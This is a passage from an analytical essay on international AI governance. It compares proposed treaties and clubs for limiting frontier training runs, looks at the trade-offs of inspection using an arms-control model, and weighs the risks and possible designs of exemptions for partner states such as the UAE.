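MIRI's researchers instead drafted a treaty open to all states. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the NPT. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a third approach, a club in which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits widely.

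| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Great powers, through their own threats and export controls | A council of the United States and China, which may add members | The United States and its allies |
| Who is bound | Rival great powers, by fear of sabotage | Every party, including the United States and China | Members, through their domestic laws |
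| How refusers fare | Cyberattacks, possibly strikes on data centres | No chips, then sanctions, sabotage or military action | Export controls to stop them undercutting members |

The MIRI draft would remove the inequality that critics of the NPT resent most, because the United States and China would have to obey the same limits as everyone else. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some models near the frontier needed in 2025. Runs above 10²² would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

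But the draft would make rule-making more unequal. The council could amend the agreement by its own consensus, even for parties that objected, while other parties could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues want a small council because AI changes quickly and a large body would react slowly. That concern is reasonable, but a government asked to give up a promising industry might not accept terms that two rivals could rewrite. China itself favours a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

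The draft also leaves room for selective enforcement. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory or in a friendly country. Each would gather its own intelligence and could act on it, which limits the other's ability to hide a breach. But that action might be sabotage or an airstrike when an inspection would have been enough.

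States that refuse to join would face much harsher treatment than India did. The draft permits attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, even in countries that never joined. A state could withdraw with a year's notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues defend this by comparing a single superintelligence anywhere to a mass nuclear exchange. But attacking a nuclear-armed state would be dangerous, so Russia or India could probably bargain for an exemption that Brazil could not get.

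*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence through threats of sabotage as a promising alternative to an AI race, but warns that projects may become very resistant to cyberattack. A rival could then enforce the limit only by firing missiles at a data centre, which would risk nuclear war. MAIM also has no procedure for deciding that a project has gone too far, so each great power would judge for itself and would presumably be slower to condemn a friend's project than an enemy's.

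### When inspection reveals too much

All three approaches need a way to learn what is happening in other countries' data centres. Intrusive inspection is the obvious way, but states have often refused it even when they had nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one that might arm and another that wants to be sure the first does not.

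The state that might arm decides whether to admit inspectors. Inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also reveal other secrets, such as weak defences or the location of targets. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than comply.

Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state will not cheat if

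(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before anyone can react, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward. *G* is what the cheat gains from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying.

With invented values of λ = 0.25, *S* = 4, *G* = 12 and *k* = 0.5, inspectors must detect at least 50 per cent of unfinished attempts. If inspection good enough to detect more than 70 per cent would also expose so much that the inspecting state would prefer to attack, any level between 50 and 70 per cent will support an agreement. If the weapon becomes more valuable and *G* rises to 16, inspectors must detect 83 per cent, and no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without the danger of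 exposure, some level of inspection would always be enough, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Their historical cases fit this well. The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s because spies could easily count them. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models and inspections would have exposed how poorly Britain was prepared. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors' visits to his palaces and security offices after he had suspended his weapons programmes. The visits could have helped the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams.

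A large data centre is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips. Verifying what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. To tell the difference, inspectors may need to see software that a company or an intelligence service wants to keep secret.

Under the MIRI draft, anyone planning a training run above the monitoring threshold would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data, and the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. A country such as France would be opening its work to two stronger competitors. The register of chip clusters would also be a list of targets, and MIRI's researchers see it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to disable. After the bombing of inspected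 plants in Iran, other governments would probably notice this risk.

Better technology could help inspections reveal fewer secrets. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could recognise banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could monitor a data centre's power use and network traffic, or require its chips to be linked by cables fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. They expect that monitoring devices built into the chips and secure against a capable government will take two to five years to develop.

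The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter for national security. That would make the agreement safer to join, but the United States and China probably have the most such facilities, so the strongest states would tend to receive the lightest inspection.

### Would an AI exception stay contained?

The three nuclear holdouts did limited damage partly because building a bomb remained slow and difficult for everyone else. AI is getting easier to build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that their draft leaves unmonitored, would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. After four years of progress at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about nine days. Uranium enrichment never became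 easier at a comparable pace. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. The effects of exempting a friendly state's research would be especially hard to contain, because its discoveries would make everyone's breaches harder to detect.

A finished model can also spread much faster than a bomb. The Khan network took years to sell Pakistan's enrichment technology to three countries, but anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters have been published. If an exempted state published its best model, the exemption would in effect extend to everyone with enough chips to run it, and the model could not be recalled. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap is still that short, withholding a closed model from a partner would only briefly delay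 its access to similar capabilities.

Exceptions for chips are easier to contain than exceptions for nuclear technology. Inspectors can visit the buildings that house chips, and chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that receives them must keep returning to the supplier, whereas it could use an enrichment plant for decades. A country with its own chip factories would depend less on suppliers, and the MIRI draft sensibly requires the council's unanimous approval before anyone transfers equipment for such factories.

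How much an exception would raise other states' demands depends on how powerful and dangerous AI becomes, which is disputed. Verdier treated nuclear exclusion as a local matter. But if a lead in AI could give one state lasting dominance, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, every country would have reason to care about every exempted programme. The risk of an accident would also grow with each exemption. If each exempted programme had a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, one programme would have an 18 per cent chance of causing one over ten years, and three would have a 45 per cent chance between them. If AI is closer to an ordinary industrial technology, an exception for the UAE should matter little to Brazil.

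A rival could also grant exemptions. If China made enough chips, it could offer them to its partners, much as it sold reactors to Pakistan. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek already publish capable models without asking where they will be used. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto exemptions the other proposed. This might keep exemptions rare, but the two could also trade them, each approving an exemption for the other's partner. No existing AI agreement gives either country such a veto, and the United States did not need China's consent to sell chips to the UAE.

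### The case for making exceptions

A partner may join only if it is granted an exception. India's exception brought inspections to 14 reactors that would otherwise have gone without them, and the Gulf deals could do something similar for AI. The UAE's largest data centre project uses American chips and involves OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies, so Washington will have some idea of what happens there and can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips. If Washington had refused to allow the deal, the UAE might have waited for Chinese suppliers.

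This argument holds only if the partner stays dependent. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states gain autonomy over time by building themselves into America's computing network. If he is right, Washington's leverage will decline, and conditions it does not impose now will be harder to impose later.

In 2025 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn argued that nonproliferation is the wrong framework for governing AI. They reasoned that nuclear weapons have one main purpose and require rare materials that inspectors can count, while AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity, and consists largely of software that people can copy. They would rather governments regulate particular uses, as they do in aviation, than try to deny the technology to most of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the comparison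 with electricity inadequate because it leaves out the danger of mass destruction.

Horowitz and Kahn's objection to the nuclear analogy holds for most uses of AI. A hospital's diagnostic software has little in common with a centrifuge, and a regime that treated them alike would quickly lose support. The objection is weaker against limits on the few largest training runs, which still need scarce chips and huge amounts of electricity. It also doesn't address the political problem that great powers favour their friends, which they do in trade and human rights as well as in nuclear policy. They would be tempted to do the same under an AI regime modelled on aviation.

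### Designs that might limit the damage

Governments could publish the conditions for an exception before anyone applies, and check whether an unfriendly state could meet them. The MIRI draft would allow exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its technical body considers safe. Any party could qualify for these by doing the permitted work, whoever its allies are. The Commerce Department also published its reasons for favouring the UAE, but a country could hardly meet them without being an American partner against Iran.

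Equal inspection would reduce the suspicion that an exempted state is hiding something worse. Complete equality is probably impossible, because a military data centre contains secrets that a commercial one does not. But the rules could vary by type of facility and still apply to every owner, so that inspectors would use the same sensors at an American military site as at a Chinese or Emirati one. India's nuclear exemption fell short of this standard, because India chose which of its reactors to open to inspection.

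An expiry date forces a government to reconsider an exemption. The UAE's two favoured companies will lose their licence-free status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or Washington renews its approval. Nobody seems to know what becoming American would involve, and American export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the companies.

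Pakistan's case suggests that expiry dates are weak on their own, since American presidents kept signing the country's yearly Pressler certificate until 1990. An expiry date is more likely to work if renewal depends on something inspectors can check, such as whether all the chips are still where they should be. The UAE's deadline concerns who owns the companies, so meeting it would not show that the chips were secure.

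A partner could also rent access to AI instead of building its own programme. West Germany accepted a similar arrangement in the 1960s, when NATO gave it a voice in nuclear planning but no share in the weapons. Most of the chips approved for Qatar may go to American-owned data centres, and the MIRI draft would let even countries outside the agreement rent monitored chips remotely. The owner could watch for forbidden training and cut off a customer that attempted it. The customer would never hold a copy of the model.

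Renting, however, carries the risk of losing service. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held in only one of them, according to EnterpriseAM. A customer may also worry that the owner will cut it off over an unrelated dispute. A country that rents its AI would need as much confidence in the service as America's allies have needed in American nuclear protection. Each time Washington used access to win a trade dispute, it would strengthen the case for building a separate programme.
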